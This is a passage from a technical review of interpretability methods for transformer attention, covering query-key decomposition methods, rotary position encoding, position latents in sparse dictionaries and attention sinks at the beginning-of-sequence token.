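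The counts do reflect something about the models. In both Gemma models, they rise and fall with a period of two layers, matching Gemma 2's alternation between layers with a limited attention window and layers that can attend to the whole text. This pattern is absent in Llama, whose layers don't alternate this way.

Individual latents have moderate effects on attention in absolute terms. The intervention ratios given earlier are very large partly because intervening on the comparison latents had almost no effect. Removing a query specialist changed the attention pattern by a median KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) of 0.010 to 0.060 in 16 of 18 sets of tests. For comparison, moving a two-way split from 95/5 to 90/10 gives a KL divergence of about 0.017. Removing a key hub changed the average attention it received from later tokens by about a tenth of a percentage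 point, though that average includes many positions where attending to the hub would serve no purpose.

The simulated patterns are harder to trust. Normalising a latent on its own treats it as the entire residual vector, but on real text it shares that vector with dozens of other latents. This makes its scores too large and the softmax too sharp. Liu and Deng reply that the ranking of latents matters more than the size of the scores. The ranking is stable across 128 heads in Gemma 2 9B, where the rank correlation between scores with and without this normalisation averaged 0.88 or higher at every layer tested. But a share such as "95% of attention" depends on the size of the scores as well as their ranking.

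The counts depend on the dictionary as well as the model. Each latent competes with the whole dictionary, whereas in actual text only the latents at earlier positions compete. Liu and Deng give this as one reason for Llama's low counts, since its dictionary has twice as many latents as the one for Gemma 2 9B. Another reason is that a wider dictionary may split one direction between two latents. Each then has only part of the original score and is less likely to pass a fixed threshold.

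The method also covers only the next layer, so it misses latents that persist in the residual stream and influence a later head. Its formulas have no term for rotary position encoding, so the pair weights strictly apply only at distance zero, where a token attends to itself. They would be misleading as predictions for text, but they take little compute and work well as a shortlist of latents worth testing.

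#### Rules for what a head writes

Friedman and colleagues start instead with a latent in a head's output and look for pairs of input latents that would activate it. In their skip-gram rules, the head must attend to a key latent and copy it in a way that activates the output latent. In the simplest case, a first-layer latent activates on "then" if "If" came earlier.

One way to choose the most important pairs is to multiply the attention score by the strength of the copying, using only the weights. Another is to measure how sensitive the output latent is to each pair on a small set of training texts. In a comparison, the second method found more of the true activations with fewer rules, but it also produced more false positives.

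The paper also describes counting rules, which skip-grams can't express. One first-layer latent fires more strongly the more often "games" appears in the text. An attention head can easily implement this with softmax. If each "games" has the same attention score as one fixed token elsewhere, such as the first, "games" receives 50% of the attention when it appears once, 67% in total when it appears twice and 75% when it appears three times. The head's output then tracks the count, although no single occurrence contains that information. An annotator who sees only the strongest examples might label this latent "games" and miss the counting.

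Two assumptions limit the rules. Each rule uses a single latent at each position, but a real attention score sums contributions from many pairs of latents, some of them negative. For example, the latents for "if" and "then" might interact positively while the latents for their positions interact negatively when the words are far apart. The search also assumes that the head copies content from the same latent that attracts its attention. A head that always attends to the previous word and copies whether it is an adjective would break this assumption, because the latent that attracts attention would encode the word's position rather than its part of speech.

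Unlike the other methods in this group, Friedman and colleagues' method required new dictionaries. They trained a dictionary with 2,048 latents on the output of each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, using 2 billion tokens of text, and reused an existing set of dictionaries for the residual stream. They evaluated 100 of each head's output latents, about 5%.

### Methods that decompose queries and keys

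A residual-stream dictionary may miss what a particular head uses, so some researchers study the head's queries and keys directly. These vectors have far fewer dimensions than the residual stream (128 per head versus 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B) and contain only the information the head can compare.

#### Contrastive covariances

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tests for a feature that the researcher names in advance. Suppose a head is thought to pick out items of a requested category from a list. One collects the query at the end of many prompts, together with keys from items that match the request ($k^+$) and keys from items that don't ($k^-$), and computes

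$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^\top\big].$$

Anything that matching and non-matching items have in common cancels out in $\Delta C$. A singular value decomposition then splits $\Delta C$ into pairs of directions that encode the match, one in query space and one in key space, and orders the pairs by strength. The feature's estimated rank is the number of pairs needed to account for 99% of the squared size of $\Delta C$.

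The researchers first tested the method on single attention heads trained to find an item by two hidden properties, each with a known number of dimensions. The method recovered both numbers when the two properties together had fewer dimensions than the head. Otherwise, the head represented them in overlapping directions and the estimates were wrong. Even when the head had enough dimensions, it split each property into its independent coordinates, so the method found the properties the researchers had defined, while the head used smaller units.

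They then studied Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct, using 2,000 prompts that list items and ask for one category. They chose the three heads that attended most to the right items. For fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries, each category's $\Delta C$ had rank one. The paper calls this interesting, but the set-up may account for much of it. Within one category, if the query varies independently of which item the key comes from, each expectation is the product of an average query and an average key. The difference between two such products with the same average query always has rank one, for any model.

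The intervention is better evidence. In 1,000 test prompts, the researchers swapped the components of two keys along the five category directions and left the rest of each key unchanged. This moved attention from the item in the requested category to the other item, far more than swapping five random dimensions did. Some attention stayed on the original item, so these heads also use something outside those five directions.

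An attention score is linear in the query, so the same directions can also split the score into parts. In an entity-binding example about objects in boxes, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits each token's score into the parts due to two known features and a remainder. Unlike a list of the strongest latent pairs, this split shows how much of the score is left unexplained, and the remainder is clearly visible in the example.

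The reviewer who suspects deception could use a method like this to test whether a given head responds to a given contrast, but it couldn't supply contrasts that nobody had thought to test. The paper lists this as a limitation and suggests finding the components without supervision. That is hard because different features have different ranks and two components may attend to the same token for different reasons.

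#### Learned query and key features

Jermyn and colleagues attempted an unsupervised version in 2025, which they call QK diagonalisation. They run a head's queries through one encoder and its keys through another, and allow the $m$th query feature to interact only with the $m$th key feature:

$$\hat{s}_{ij} = \sum_m g_m(q_i)\, h_m(k_j).$$

The full table of pair weights would become a list with one entry per feature, which a person could go through. Training compares the attention pattern computed from these scores with the head's real pattern and penalises active features.

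The simplest form of the method, in which each encoder gives one number per feature, didn't reproduce attention patterns well. The team couldn't find a setting that brought the normalised error down to about 0.25 while keeping the number of active features well below the head's dimension. In almost every variant, about a thousand features contributed nearly all of the reconstruction. These were all induction features, which attend to the token that followed an earlier, similar token. The other features were inactive or cancelled one another out. Training more features didn't help.

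The induction features were easy to interpret and more specific than expected. One handles surnames, and another handles syllables that begin with C or K. Still, the team suspects that a reasonable number of features with a single value each can't model attention patterns, and moved on to features that compare several values at once. This suspicion would fit the contrastive results, in which some features needed several dimensions, but the researchers describe all this as preliminary and don't rule out faults in how they trained the features.

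*Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* shrinks the table differently, by letting any query latent interact with any key latent but penalizing each interaction. As Kamath and colleagues describe the method, it learns the dictionaries together with a mask over these interactions, and the penalty keeps the mask sparse.

#### Tracing what caused one attention weight

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, use no learned features at all. Their method, ACC++, improves on a 2025 method called attention-causal communication (ACC), by two of the same researchers. It decomposes a head's own matrix:

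$$W_{QK} = \sum_r \sigma_r\, u_r v_r^\top, \qquad x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_r (x_q \cdot u_r)\,\sigma_r\,(v_r \cdot x_k).$$

Each pair of directions $u_r$ and $v_r$ is a possible channel through which earlier parts of the model can influence where the head attends. Each earlier head, each earlier MLP and the token's embedding can write into each channel, so every combination of component and channel is a candidate signal. A head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 Small has 118 earlier components and 64 channels, which makes about 7,500 candidates on the query side.

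ACC++ ranks candidate signals by their effect on one attention weight and removes them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the explanation for that weight. ACC++ then repeats the procedure on the heads that produced those signals, tracing the circuit back through the model. It needs one run of the model and no alternative prompts.

The earlier version of ACC approximated softmax with a linear function. ACC++ uses the actual attention weight, so a signal that raises every position's score equally gets no credit. The ranking therefore accounts for competition between positions, which a list of the terms in a single score doesn't. This change and the finer division into candidates make the circuits much smaller. When the task was to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, circuits for Gemma 2 2B shrank from 688 components and 7,086 connections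 to 87 components and 215 connections.

A small circuit is only useful if people can tell what its signals mean. Franco and colleagues took tens of thousands of signals from the name task and had a language model describe the token pairs in general text on which each signal was strongest. They then tested whether each description fitted those pairs better than random ones, which is a low bar. The descriptions reliably passed for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the three models.

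The descriptions showed that GPT-2 Small's circuits for the name task fell into two groups, according to whether the right name came first or second in the opening pair. For "Jack and Kelly", where Kelly is the answer, four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a parallel pair, and a later head uses this to find the answer. When the right name comes first, that later head relies on vaguer cues about repeated structure. These results fit Kissane and colleagues' finding that the model tracks whether a name comes before or after "and". Circuits in Pythia-160M varied more with the wording of the sentence than with the order of the names.

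ACC++ handles rotary encoding by rotating the token vectors before applying $W_{QK}$, so each head needs only one matrix. This gives the correct score, but position is mixed into the vectors and doesn't appear as a separate cause. The method also stops at MLPs, so it can show that an MLP wrote a signal but not what caused the MLP to write it. The threshold is a rule of thumb. A trace counts as successful if it explains the attention weight. Removing some of the signals often changed performance on the name task too, but a trace can still explain a weight that hardly affects the output.

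### Methods that replace attention

If a model's attention heads each do several unrelated jobs, it might be easier to train a new attention layer whose heads each do one job than to interpret the original heads. Jermyn and colleagues tried this with an attention replacement layer, which has many more heads than the original layer and is trained to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Each new head acts as a feature, with its own rule for which positions to attend to and what to copy from them.

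The difficulty is to make the heads simple without breaking up behaviour that belongs together. The team's penalty for each head is

$$\big[L_{\text{nuc}}(W_{QK})\; L_{\text{nuc}}(W_{OV})\big]^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1,$$

where $L_{\text{nuc}}$, the nuclear norm, is the sum of a matrix's singular values and $W_{OV}$ is the product of the output and value matrices. Two small cases show why $\beta$ has to be in this range. If one head performs two unrelated one-dimensional tasks of unit strength, both norms are 2 and the penalty is $4^\beta$. Two separate heads would cost 2 in total, so the penalty favours separating them if $\beta > \tfrac12$. Now take an induction head that finds a match in one dimension and copies two dimensions of content. It costs $2^\beta$. Dividing the content between two heads with the same attention pattern would cost 2, so the head stays whole if $\beta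 < 1$.

Some heads in the replacement layer implemented recognisable skip-gram rules or induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. The researchers' best guess is that they hadn't optimised the training well. It was hard to run efficiently with so many heads, there were many possible loss functions and settings, and they had no clear measure of which version was better. They still think the approach could work, though not easily. Their later multi-token transcoders avoid the problem by reusing the original heads' attention patterns, so they can't explain those patterns.

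Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), from 2025, is another trained surrogate for attention layers. Franco and colleagues object that the features learned by this family of methods, including ordinary SAEs, may not be unique or stable, and that training relies on activations without using the model's own parameters. The first objection is serious because SAEs are unstable across random seeds. A surrogate layer could match every output of the original layer while computing its attention patterns differently.

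One could also continue training the model with a penalty that pushes each head to attend to fewer positions. There would be fewer attention weights to explain, and they would be the real weights of a working model. But that model would differ from the one people use, and a suite trained on the original's activations might fit it less well.

### From one prompt to the rest of the text

Most of these case studies name heads, for example "agreement head", based on a few prompts. Kamath and colleagues warn that their labels describe what a head does on the prompt they are studying, and that they don't expect it to do only that elsewhere. The "agreement head" label held up in one small test, where the heads checked sums as well as colours. But in the name task, the same head of GPT-2 Small receives markedly different signals depending on the order of the names.

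Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of GPT-2 Small's heads have at least two unrelated roles, which suggests that the second case is more typical. Researchers therefore need to treat a role found on one prompt as a hypothesis and check where the head attends across a large and varied body of text. Franco and colleagues come closest to doing this with their automatic descriptions, but they check individual signals rather than a head's whole behaviour.

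### What each method needs

| Method | New training | Models tested | Heads examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK attributions (Kamath and colleagues) | None, given residual dictionaries at every layer | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Those important on chosen prompts |
| Weight-based account (Liu and Deng) | None, given the same dictionaries | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama-3.1-8B | All heads in the layer after each dictionary |
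| Rules (Friedman and colleagues) | A dictionary for each head's output | GPT-2 Small | All 144, with 100 output latents each |
| Contrastive covariances (*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*) | None, but needs contrasting examples | Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, Qwen 3-4B Instruct | A few per task |
| QK diagonalisation (Jermyn and colleagues) | Query and key encoders | Not named | Single heads, or all heads in one layer |
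| ACC++ (Franco and colleagues) | None | GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B, mGPT | Those in each prompt's circuit |

Someone who has only a published suite and the model's weights can use QK attributions and the weight-based account. Contrastive covariances and ACC++ don't need the suite. The other methods require new dictionaries or a new attention layer.

Two of these methods cover all or nearly all of a model's heads, but neither explains all those heads' attention patterns on real text. Liu and Deng tabulated results for almost every head in three models, but they simulated attention between latents, without text or positions. Friedman and colleagues studied every head on real text, but only in GPT-2 Small, and they used a small sample of latents and a lenient test.

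## How position enters the computation

Two pairs of tokens can have identical residual vectors and still get different attention scores because one pair is further apart. Most methods for explaining attention leave this effect out.

The third premise behind a feature inventory was that the dictionaries cover every position. Apart from the first token, which is a special case, this holds fairly well for position information in the residual stream, at least in texts about as long as the dictionaries' training texts. But some position information never enters the residual stream, so none of these dictionaries could have a latent for it.

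### Rotary position encoding

Gemma and Llama use rotary position encoding. Each head computes its query and key from the residual stream as usual. The model then rotates both vectors by angles proportional to their tokens' positions, and only afterwards takes the dot product. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, the attention score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(R_i q_i)\cdot(R_j k_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

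The two rotations partly cancel, so position affects the score only through the distance $i-j$. Moving both tokens 100 places further along doesn't change the score if their queries and keys stay the same.

Take a head with only two dimensions. Let the query and the key both be the unit vector $(1, 0)$, and let the rotation be one radian per token. Leaving out the scaling factor, the score is the cosine of the distance:

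| Distance in tokens | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.00 | 0.54 | −0.42 | −0.99 | 0.96 |

If the same key occurs at distances 1 and 3, and there are no other positions to attend to, softmax gives the nearer one 82% of the attention. The residual vectors at the two positions can be identical, and if they are, even a perfect dictionary would list the same latents for both.

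At distance 6 the score is back up to 0.96, so a single rotation speed is a poor measure of distance. Real heads have many dimensions, grouped into pairs that rotate at different speeds. Let $\theta_p$ be the speed of pair $p$, let $|q_p|$ and $|k_p|$ be the lengths of the query and key within that pair, and let $\varphi_p$ be the angle between them before rotation. Then

$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; s_{ij} = \sum_p |q_p|\,|k_p| \cos\!\big(\varphi_p + (i-j)\,\theta_p\big).$$

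The residual vectors determine the lengths and the starting angles, and the distance shifts each angle. A pair that turns one radian per token can separate neighbouring positions, but one that turns 0.0001 radians per token moves only 0.1 radians in 1,000 tokens, which lowers a cosine of 1 to 0.995. A head whose weights mostly use slow pairs therefore has nearly the same scores at every distance, while a head that uses fast pairs can pick out the previous token.

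Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that rotary encoding brings positional information into the scores that is absent from the residual stream. They expect their expansion into pairs of latents to carry over, and the formula suggests that they are right. The weight for latents $m$ and $n$ becomes a function of distance:

$$P_{mn}(i-j) = \frac{d_m^\top W_Q^\top R_{j-i}\, W_K\, d_n}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

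In the two-dimensional example, a pair weight of +1 at distance 0 becomes −0.99 at distance 3. A table computed without the rotation, like Liu and Deng's, would have the wrong sign at distance 3. Including distance also makes the table much larger. For a 16K dictionary, separate tables for distances 0 to 1,023 would contain about 275 billion pair weights per head. In a head with 128 dimensions, each pair's curve over distance is a sum of 64 cosines, so the weights could be stored more compactly, but a person would still have to interpret the curves.

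A wider residual-stream dictionary wouldn't capture this effect of distance, because the rotated vectors are never written to the residual stream. The model doesn't rotate the value vectors, so distance affects the attention output only through the attention weights.

A dictionary trained on the rotated queries and keys would need several latents around a circle to describe the single key $(1, 0)$ in the example, because rotation moves that key to a different point on the circle at each position. It seems better to describe queries and keys before rotation and add the distance afterwards.

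### Local and global layers

Gemma also restricts how far some layers can attend. Gemma 2 alternates local layers, which have a limited attention window, with global ones, and Gemma 3 has several local layers for each global one. A local head gives zero attention weight to any position outside its window, whatever latents are active there and however large their pair weights are.

Neighbouring layers with similar residual latents can behave differently, and one reason is that some layers attend globally while others attend only within a local window. Suppose a reviewer wants to know how an instruction at the start of a long conversation influences a reply at the end. A global layer can fetch the instruction directly, but local layers can only pass it along through intermediate positions, in steps that each fit within one window. The residual dictionaries might have a latent for the instruction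 at each of those positions, but the reviewer would need to know each layer's type to work out which routes are possible.

Tests on short texts can miss this effect entirely. Lieberum and colleagues computed all their metrics on sequences of 1,024 tokens. A local layer with a window of, say, 4,096 tokens could attend to the whole of such a sequence, so it would behave just like a global layer.

### Position in the residual stream

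Rotary encoding gives an attention head the distances between tokens, but a model may also need a token's absolute position in the text or the sentence. It can compute this and write it to the residual stream. For example, a head whose scores are all equal gives each of the $n$ available positions a weight of $1/n$. If the first token's value vector has a component that the others lack, the head's output contains that component at a tenth of its original size at position 10 and a thousandth at position 1,000. The component's size therefore indicates absolute position, and a dictionary can learn a latent for it. Models may well compute position in other ways too.

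In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found latents that track position in Gemma Scope's 16K residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. They studied dense latents, which they define as those active on more than 10% of tokens. For each one, they projected the model's activations on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens onto the latent's direction. They then measured the rank correlation between this projection and the distance from the last full stop, from the last line break and from the start of the text. They counted a latent as tracking position if the absolute correlation was above 0.4.

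Latents that track position within a sentence or paragraph are common before layer 10, while latents for position in the whole text occur throughout the model. The paragraph latents seem to follow real paragraphs, since one in layer 5 behaved the same when line breaks were added purely as formatting. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model keeps positional information in a consistent direction because it is always relevant. For example, knowing how long a sentence has run helps the model predict a full stop.

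This is good evidence that the residual stream contains position signals and that dictionaries can find their directions. However, the tests for position latents are correlational, with no intervention to show that the model uses them. They also measure the projection onto a latent's direction, not the latent's activation, which is zero below its threshold, so a direction can track position at every token while the latent is active on only part of the range. Sentence and paragraph latents are also hard to tell apart because line breaks and full stops tend to occur together.

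#### Whether dense latents are real

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents represent anything in the model or are a by-product of training the dictionary. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared again. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16K and 32K latents.

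So dense latents respond to something in the residual stream, but this test bears only indirectly on position. Layer 25 is the last layer, where many dense latents relate to the output. About a fifth of the dense latents there raise or lower the probability of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Another 40% align with directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts, and some of these influence how confident the prediction is.

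Most of the densest latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. This makes sense because a latent's activation can't be negative, so a quantity that takes both positive and negative values needs one latent for each sign. Each pair describes a line. If several lines form a subspace, training does little to align the dictionary with the model's own axes, since many of the latents will be active whichever axes it learns. Consistent with this, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, reports that the subspace of these latents is stable across random seeds, but the individual latents are not.

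Some dense latents in the middle layers don't have a fixed meaning. For example, a pair at layer 12 switches between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and used a language model to classify which of the two topics each continuation resembled. It classified 2% to 5% of cases as unclear when the example topics came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. This suggests that the pair acts as a slot for whatever topic is current, although the researchers can't rule out that it represents a general property that is hard to describe. An inventory could include such a slot, but a reader couldn't tell from the entry what the slot holds in a given text.

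Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents they found, and think that some may be noisy mixtures of sparse features.

### Penalising frequent latents

The suites differ widely in how many dense latents they contain. In Gemma Scope, a cluster of extremely frequent latents remains even when the width increases from 16K to 524K. He and colleagues aimed for fewer than 2% of latents to fire on more than 10% of tokens, which allows about 650 in a 32K dictionary. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind used a penalty on frequent latents that left none firing on more than 10% of tokens in the residual-stream dictionaries it evaluated.

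The penalty is meant to make dictionaries easier to interpret. In Google DeepMind's automated test on Gemma 3 1B, however, frequent latents scored only slightly lower than rare ones. A reader of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a 2025 post by the same team, objected that frequent latents might be basis directions for something the model represents densely. If so, splitting them into rarer latents could raise interpretability scores while moving the dictionary further from the model's features. Sun and colleagues, including Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who worked on both Gemma Scope suites, make much the same criticism.

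It is unclear how this penalty affects a position signal, because Sun and colleagues studied dictionaries for Gemma 2 and GPT-2, and the Gemma Scope 2 paper has no results on position latents. What follows is conjecture based on how latents work.

Suppose position runs along a straight line in the residual stream. Each latent has a single threshold, so a latent that depends only on position can fire for all positions past some point or all positions before it, but not for only a band in the middle. Without the penalty, two opposite latents could each cover half of the text. If the penalty limits each latent to 10% of positions, one could cover the first tenth and the other the last tenth, leaving the middle 80% without a position latent. The position signal there would have to go into the error term or into latents for other things, such as one that fires on commas late in a text.

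A curved signal would be easier to split among latents. If position $p$ corresponds to the point $(\cos p, \sin p)$ on a circle, a latent with the direction $(\cos p_0, \sin p_0)$ computes $\cos(p - p_0)$, which is highest at $p_0$ and falls off on both sides. With a threshold of about 0.95, it would fire on a tenth of the circle, so ten such latents could cover all of it. They would preserve the information about position, but a reader would have to work out that all ten represent one quantity. At the lower of the two sparsity levels in the layer-complete set, which has a target of 10 active latents, position would take up about one of them on every token.

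At least one position signal in Gemma 3 is curved. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that the average activation for each character position within a line forms a smooth spiral at layers 18 and 22 of the 4B model. It also reports neurons in these layers that respond most strongly at particular positions. However, the subspace containing the curve has a stronger causal effect in layers 0 to 5, where the curve looks more like a line compressed at one end. The signal may therefore be easiest to split into latents in layers where it has less causal effect. Position in the whole text could have a different shape from position within a line.

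One could test the conjecture by training linear probes to predict position from the original activations, from the reconstructions and from the error terms. If position were readable from the originals and the error terms but not from the reconstructions, the penalty would be a likely cause. Comparing dictionaries trained with and without the penalty would show whether it is.

### Reconstruction error along a text

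Even without any latent for position, a dictionary could do better in one part of a text than in another. Lieberum and colleagues measured this for 131K dictionaries at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. At all three sites, the error rises quickly from close to zero over the first few tokens. After that, the sites differ:

- For attention outputs, the error keeps rising but is nearly flat after 100 tokens.
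- For MLP outputs, it peaks at around the tenth token and then declines slightly.
- For the residual stream, it keeps rising and levels off more gradually.

Lieberum and colleagues found similar curves for other layers, widths and sparsity levels. They suggest that attention does more when the context is long, whereas MLPs do much local processing, such as recognising short phrases. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) also reports that later positions are harder to reconstruct, and suggests that the residual stream contains more features there. These explanations are compatible, but neither paper tested them directly.

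The low error at early positions doesn't necessarily mean that the dictionaries cover them better. The curves show raw reconstruction loss, which isn't adjusted for how much the activations vary at each position. If early activations vary less, a small error could still be a large share of that variation. Delta loss would be more informative, but Lieberum and colleagues found it too noisy to measure the effect of position reliably. Delta loss was perhaps slightly lower for the first few tokens, mainly in the residual stream.

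The published averages mostly reflect the later, flatter part of the curves, because the first 100 tokens make up only about a tenth of a 1,024-token sequence. Many circuit studies use prompts of a sentence or two, where the residual-stream error is lower. A dictionary that works well on a short prompt like "Aunt Sally" may leave out more in the middle of a long document.

### Longer texts

He et al. trained Llama Scope on texts cut to 1,024 tokens, then tested its residual-stream dictionaries at layer 15 on longer texts. They took 166 documents of more than 8,192 tokens from L-Eval, a long-context benchmark, and cut each to 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the squared error was 0.0086, 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55.

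This is a modest decline for texts eight times as long, and it supports the idea that latents learned at one position mostly carry over to others. Some of the 12% may come from using different documents rather than longer ones. But the dictionaries used more latents and still reconstructed the activations less well, so they were evidently less suited to the activations from the longer texts.

He et al. say the decline levels off at around 8,192 tokens. Their test ends there, so it can't show whether the error stays level in longer texts. Llama-3.1-8B accepts texts of up to 128,000 tokens, about 16 times as long. The test also covered only the residual stream at one layer, and it didn't measure delta loss. Attention outputs might be affected more, because heads in a long text can attend over distances that never occurred in the dictionaries' training data.

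The Gemma suites provide less evidence on this point. Google DeepMind evaluated Gemma Scope 2 on 1,024-token sequences, as it had the first suite, and the paper includes no measurements of error by position and no test on longer texts. Sun and colleagues found their position latents in texts of the same length, so it is unclear whether those latents still track position at token 50,000.

Average error is also a weak test for features missing from a dictionary. Suppose a model has a feature for an instruction that conflicts with one given 20,000 tokens earlier. No 1,024-token text could activate it, so a dictionary trained on such texts would have no examples from which to learn a latent for it. If the feature were active on one token in a thousand, missing it would hardly change the average error, even on texts long enough to activate it. He et al. expect that a little extra training on long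 texts would improve their dictionaries, but they left this for future work.

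## The beginning-of-sequence token

The third premise also covers the first position of a text, and Gemma Scope and Llama Scope trained no dictionary on it. This omission matters because, in many models, most attention heads give that position a large share of their attention.

### What the suites left out

Gemma Scope discarded the activations at the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, the end-of-sequence (EOS) token and padding, the filler that brings short texts up to a fixed length. Llama Scope put a BOS token in front of every document but discarded the activations at the BOS and EOS tokens. In both suites, the model still read BOS, so later positions could attend to it, but the dictionaries were trained only on activations from the remaining positions.

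The dictionaries for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B also leave out the user prefix, the fixed tokens that open a user's turn. Lieberum and colleagues say they excluded these tokens because they have a much larger norm (vector length) than others and are the same in every document. They don't explain why they left out BOS, but its large norm is probably one reason. Suppose the BOS vector is 100 times as long as a typical vector. Its squared length is then 10,000 times as large, or about ten times the total for the other 1,023 vectors in a text of 1,024 tokens. Training a dictionary on squared error would then go largely toward reconstructing that one vector.

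The Gemma Scope 2 paper doesn't state whether training excluded the BOS token. The exclusion probably still applies, because Google DeepMind largely kept the earlier training method and discusses only the differences in detail.

Both Gemma teams also masked special tokens when they averaged their evaluation results, so the published L0 and FVU figures don't measure how well a dictionary reconstructs the BOS vector. Delta loss is harder to interpret, because splicing in a bad reconstruction at BOS could raise the loss on every later token, and masking BOS in the average wouldn't hide that. But the teams mention masking only for the averages and don't say whether they spliced in reconstructions at BOS, so a low delta loss isn't evidence that the dictionaries reconstruct BOS well.

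### Attention sinks and massive activations

An attention sink is a position that receives a large share of attention regardless of its content. The term comes from work on language models that process continuous streams of text. Sinks tend to occur with massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of a token's residual vector. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) notes that the first token acts as a sink even if it isn't BOS.

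*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the sink rate, the percentage of heads that give the first position more than 0.3 of their attention. It also measures the model's loss, excluding the first position so that runs with and without BOS are comparable.

| Model | Sink rate with BOS | Sink rate without BOS | Without BOS, from the third layer on | Loss with BOS | Loss without BOS |
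|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.7% | 89.4% | 95.4% | 2.66 | 2.79 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90.3% | 79.5% | 90.9% | 3.22 | 3.32 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 87.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2.44 | 2.39 |

In the Llama models, removing BOS weakens the sink only in the first two layers. From the third layer on, whatever token comes first acts as the sink. The loss still rises, by 0.13 in the 8B model, which corresponds to a drop of about 12% in the average probability of the correct next token. One likely reason is that the text's first token is now the sink, and later layers can no longer read much of its content.

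In Mistral, by contrast, the sink almost disappears without the BOS token, and the loss falls slightly. The model has learned to use BOS as a sink, but not whichever token comes first. Peng and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's sliding attention window, which puts the first token out of reach for much of a long training text.

These figures come from texts of at most 64 tokens, and the sink rate tends to fall as texts get longer, according to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. They also shouldn't be applied directly to Gemma, which mixes local (sliding-window) and global layers. Peng and colleagues cite earlier work on other models with this mix, in which the global layers had a sink at the first position and the local layers did not.

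*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) separated the effect of the token from that of its position by swapping BOS with the 16th token. In Llama-2-7B, the sink rate at the first position fell only from 0.932 to 0.918, and BOS also attracted a sink in its new position. So both the token and the position can produce a sink.

#### How the first position becomes a sink

The position effect arises because the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector, while every later token's output is an average of several.

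Peng and colleagues use a simple model to show why this matters. Let all value vectors have length 1 and an average cosine similarity of $c^2$ to one another. For attention weights $a_j$, the expected squared length of the output $z$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z\|^2 = \sum_j a_j^2 + c^2 \sum_{j \neq k} a_j a_k = c^2 + (1-c^2)\sum_j a_j^2,$$

where the second step uses the fact that the weights sum to one. At the first position the only weight is 1, so the length is 1. With $c^2 = 0.25$ and attention spread evenly over 64 positions, the length falls to about 0.51. The measured lengths in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, without BOS, also fall, from 0.87 at the first token to 0.66 at the ninth and 0.59 at the 65th.

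The MLPs in the first two blocks then amplify this small difference into a very long vector that points in nearly the same direction for every text. Peng and colleagues also cite an intervention by Li and colleagues (2026), who stopped a token in the middle of a text from attending to anything before it. This turned the token into a sink, but making a token's vector longer did not do so alone.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the massive activations to a few early MLPs. These MLPs multiply two functions of their input, so their output can grow with the square of the input along certain directions. The large values then persist in the residual stream through the middle layers.

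RMSNorm then removes most of what distinguishes one such vector from another. For example, a vector with 4,096 entries, one of them 1,000 and the rest about 1 in size, has a root mean square of about 15.7. Normalisation therefore reduces the large entry to about 64 and the others to about 0.06. Without the large entry, the others would have stayed at about 1. As a result, a head computes nearly the same key from this position in every text, and it will have a sink there if its queries align with that key.

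### Why heads attend to the first token

The most common explanation for the attention heads give the first token is that softmax forces them to attend to something even when no token is relevant. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an overview, describes the first token as a dump for this unused attention and says it sometimes gets 20% to 50% of the total.

A head writes little into the residual stream when it puts most of its attention on one position with a very short value vector. If it spread its attention evenly, it would write the average of all the value vectors. If BOS gets 90% of the attention and its value vector is a tenth as long as the others, the head's output is at most $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.19$ times the usual length of a value vector. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found that the first token's keys and values are much shorter than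 those of other tokens, even though its residual vector is very long. Its keys still attract attention because they are at a small angle to the queries.

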